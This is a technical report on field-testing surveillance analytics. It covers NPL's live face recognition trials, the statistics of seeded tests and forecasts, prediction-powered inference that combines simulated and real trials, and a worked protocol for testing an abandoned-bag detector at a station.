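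British police used this design for live face recognition. Laboratory tests by NIST had already shown that the algorithm was strong, and the police wanted to know how it performed in operational environments (Science & Technology in Policing, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2023). The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran the test during five police deployments in London and Cardiff (Mansfield, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, 2023).

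The NPL sent 401 people, mostly actors and extras, through the crowds. Each was to walk past the cameras ten times, and staff scanned their badges to log every walk. The police left these people off their live watchlists to avoid disrupting the operation. The NPL later ran the recorded video against watchlists that included them.

The software recognised people on 89 per cent of their walks, but the rate varied from 83 to 94 per cent depending on conditions at the scene. It was lower when the area in front of the cameras was crowded. The walkers under 18 all came on the busiest day, so the test couldn't fully separate the effect of age from that of crowding. Spreading each group over all the days would have avoided this.

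The NPL kept the video, which made later tests much cheaper. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (NPL, 2026) used this footage to test the Corsight software that Essex Police uses. The software recognised people on 84 to 93 per cent of walks, depending on the place and date. But every filming day was bright and sunny, and the walkers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. These favourable conditions may be another reason the software did much better in this test than in the Cambridge researchers' test.

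Small seeded tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if a system detects all n events, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Seeded events | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 30 | 2 | 20% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

These bounds assume that the events are independent, but repeated performances by one actor are not. If each actor performs m times and one actor's outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the n events are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Thirty events by three actors with ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to about eight, and the upper bound after a perfect result rises from 9.5 to 31 per cent. For a security test, thirty actors who each perform once are therefore much better than three who each perform ten times. The biometric framework standard, ISO/IEC (2021),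 has a separate clause on collecting several trials from each person.

Seeded tests use the site's own cameras, lighting, network, settings and bystanders. Their main weakness is that the events are acted, so the tests can't show whether real intruders behave like the actors.

### Forecasting field results before installation

The most direct way to find out whether test scores predict field performance is to use them to make forecasts and check the results. Before each installation, the tester uses the test score to forecast recall and the false alarm rate, with an interval for each, and deposits the forecasts with a third party. After installation, people who have not seen the forecasts measure both figures in the field. The study then reports the average forecast error and how often the measured values fell within the intervals.

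The forecasts also need a baseline, such as the average recall at earlier sites. If that average predicts recall at the next site as well as the test score does, the test does not improve the forecast.

A study that reports a correlation needs many sites. If the observed correlation between forecast and field recall is 0.80, the 95 per cent interval depends on the number of sites as follows:

| Sites | 95% interval for the correlation |
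|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

It would take about 27 sites to rule out a true correlation below 0.6, and about 75 to rule out one below 0.7. Ten cameras at one station don't count as ten sites, because they share a building, passengers and an installer.

Measurement error in the field results lowers the correlation too. Suppose true recall averages 0.80 across sites with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the tester measures it with 30 seeded events per site. A third of the variation in measured recall would then come from chance, and even perfect forecasts of true recall would have an expected correlation of only 0.82 with the measurements. With 100 events per site, the expected correlation would be 0.93.

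Nobody relies on a product's alerts during shadow operation, so evaluators can include products that failed a certification test. They can also run several products on copies of the same video feed to rank the products fairly at each site.

Cost is the main obstacle, since a useful study would need dozens of sites and the cooperation of competing vendors. By the time it finished, some of the products would have new detectors.

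### Combining many simulated results with a few real ones

A tester can use simulation to make a small real test more precise, without assuming that the simulation is accurate. Suppose the tester wants to measure a detector's recall at a station over a long list of possible bag drops that vary in position, bag type, crowding and light. The tester picks 100 drops at random from the list, stages them at the station and also renders them. The tester then renders another 2,000 random drops without staging them.

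The detector finds 76 of the 100 staged bags and 88 of their rendered twins (74 in both versions). It finds 90 per cent of the other 2,000 rendered bags. Treating those 2,000 as real would give a recall of 0.90, with a narrow interval of 0.89 to 0.91 that is almost certainly wrong.

Prediction-powered inference uses the pairs to correct this figure. With y for a real result and s for a simulated one (1 for detected, 0 for missed), the estimate is

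(average of s over the 2,000) + (average of y − s over the 100 pairs) = 0.90 + (0.76 − 0.88) = 0.78.

The simulation's bias cancels out because, on average, it raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount. If the detector found every bag in the simulation, the simulation would be useless, but the estimate would still be 1 + (0.76 − 1) = 0.76, the same as from the real events alone.

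An improved version multiplies the simulated results by a weight λ, which is smaller when the simulation is less informative:

estimate = ȳ + λ(s̄₂₀₀₀ − s̄₁₀₀) = 0.76 + 0.64 × (0.90 − 0.88) = 0.77.

The best λ is the covariance of y and s divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of s, for n pairs and N extra simulated events. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. Its variance with the best λ is

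Var(y)/n × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results in the pairs. Here ρ is 0.51, and the 95 per cent interval is 0.70 to 0.85, compared with 0.68 to 0.84 from the staged drops alone. The same gain in precision would take about 33 more staged drops, so 2,000 rendered events are worth about 33 real ones.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many real labels such a study needs. With plenty of predictions, that number falls by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and real labels. Here the predictions are simulated outcomes, so halving the number of staged events requires a correlation of about 0.71 between real and simulated outcomes for individual events. A high correlation between the average scores of different products is not enough.

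Published savings in real-world data range from very large to none. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses control variates, an older technique with almost the same formula. It estimated how close a self-driving car comes to other vehicles at intersections from 138 real drives, simulated versions of those drives and 781 further simulations. Reaching the same precision with real drives alone would have taken 807 of them. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, which is much higher than a security tester should expect. The simulator reconstructed recorded drives, and the study measured a distance, which carries more information than a yes-or-no detection.

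Their test of a four-legged robot had the opposite result. Simulated and real errors in following speed commands had a correlation of only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations barely reduced the variance. The team then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used 50 of the 200 real tests, so the net reduction in variance was only about 6 per cent.

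Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, had a robot arm pick up objects in 60 paired trials. Simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25 per cent when the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and by over 20 per cent when it was 0.59. There was no reduction when the correlation was about −0.05. The first two reductions are smaller than the rule of thumb predicts, probably in part because the team used wider intervals that are valid for small samples. They warn that the usual control-variate intervals can miss the true value too often when there are few real trials.

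Both methods require the tester to choose the real events at random from the same list as the simulated ones. Luo and colleagues note that testers often concentrate on interesting or dangerous cases instead, and would then have to correct for this by weighting. The methods also estimate an average, so they can hide a condition in which the system nearly always fails.

### Searching for weaknesses in simulation

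Using a simulation to find a system's weaknesses requires less trust in the simulation than using it to predict recall. The tester starts with a rendered event that the system detects, changes one thing at a time (the size of the bag, the angle of the sun, the number of passers-by) and notes where detection fails. The tester then stages the same conditions at a real site to see whether detection fails there too. Hofmeijer and colleagues call this use of synthetic data a "probe".

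Harmless twins can reveal false alarms in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues rendered matching normal clips for incidents including an unattended bag. For a station, the twin of an abandoned bag could be a bag whose owner sits down behind it. Making these pairs requires exact control over the scene. Nguyen and colleagues rejected text-to-video generators because these broke the laws of physics in scenes with several people and blocked requests to show children.

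A search across many conditions will find some apparent weaknesses that are due to chance. Suppose a system detects 90 per cent of bags in every condition, and the tester tries 200 conditions with 20 clips each. In about two conditions, the system will detect 14 or fewer of the 20 bags. The tester should therefore repeat the worst conditions with new renderings before paying actors.

A test on real footage should compare the suspect condition with an ordinary one. If the system detects 22 of 40 bags in low sun and 36 of 40 in even light, the difference is 35 percentage points (95% interval 17 to 53), and the weakness is real. The test takes only a few hours of filming, so little is lost if it finds no difference.

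Missing a real weakness is more serious. At the Eindhoven junction, for example, this method would have missed the system's weakness in rain at night. Finding no weaknesses this way is therefore poor evidence that the system has none.

### A protocol for an abandoned-bag detector

A station operator is considering a detector for 20 cameras that run 18 hours a day. The numbers here are examples, and a real operator would have to set its own based on its risks and staffing. The operator in this example writes down the whole protocol before anyone sees a result.

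The operator first adopts the distance rule (ten metres for 60 seconds) as its definition, and an alert is correct if it comes within the next 30 seconds. Reviewers may use every camera in the station to find the owner, even if the software uses only one. They also record whether staff would have needed to check the bag, so that alerts for cleaning trolleys and waiting owners count towards the workload.

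The vendor then has two weeks to set up the system. It may use only footage from those weeks, and it must send the same installer it would send to any other customer. The operator renders a copy of the concourse and uses it to look for conditions in which the system performs poorly. After closing time, actors leave 30 bags in view of the installed cameras, including some in the conditions where the system did worst in simulation. An empty station is an easy case, so this stage is only for finding faults such as a badly drawn zone. The vendor corrects them, and the operator records the software version, thresholds, zones and a reference picture from each camera. Nobody may change any of these during the main test.

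The main test is four weeks of shadow operation in which reviewers check every alert. During those weeks, 100 people each leave one bag, with 25 bags in each of four conditions (quiet, crowded, low sun and evening). The times and places are random within each condition. The difficulty grades in IEC's standard could suggest other conditions. Station control has the schedule, and someone watches each bag from a distance.

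The system must meet all three criteria:

| Measure | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded bags detected | At least 87 of 100 | Gives 95% confidence that recall for such bags is above 0.80 |
| Seeded bags detected in each condition | At least 19 of 25 | Catches a condition in which the system often fails |
| Alerts that need no action | At most 40 a day on average, with a 95% upper bound below 50 | Staff have time to check about 50 a day |

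The operator calculates the upper bound in the last row from daily totals, because false alarms cluster.

A system with a true recall of 0.90 would meet the first criterion 88 per cent of the time, and one with a recall of 0.85 about 35 per cent of the time. A vendor whose system fails may try once more, with new actors and places. Unlimited attempts would undermine the criterion, since the system with a recall of 0.85 has a 72 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A system that detects only 60 per cent of bags in crowds would reach the second criterion's threshold of 19 out of 25 about 7 per cent of the time.

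Reviewers also watch 200 random hours of alert-free footage. The result is too imprecise to use as a pass mark, but the operator investigates every missed bag the reviewers find. The operator may also render the 100 seeded drops and many more in simulation to estimate recall more precisely. The operator bases the pass decision only on the real events, so it doesn't depend on how closely simulated and real results correlate.

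A pass applies only to the system as tested, so software compares each camera's view with its reference picture every day. If someone moves, refocuses or replaces a camera, the installer checks the zone and the operator places ten test bags in front of that camera. Ten detections out of ten would still allow a miss rate of 26 per cent, so this check can reveal only gross faults.

Before a software update, the operator replays the four weeks of recorded footage through the old and new versions and reviews every alert that differs. If the analytics run inside the cameras, the operator instead tries the new version on a few cameras in shadow operation. The operator then seeds 30 new bags and accepts at most two misses, which again gives 95 per cent confidence that recall is above 0.80. An update that replaces the detector requires the full four-week test. The first winter after a summer test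 also requires it, because the sun will be lower and passengers will be wearing dark coats.
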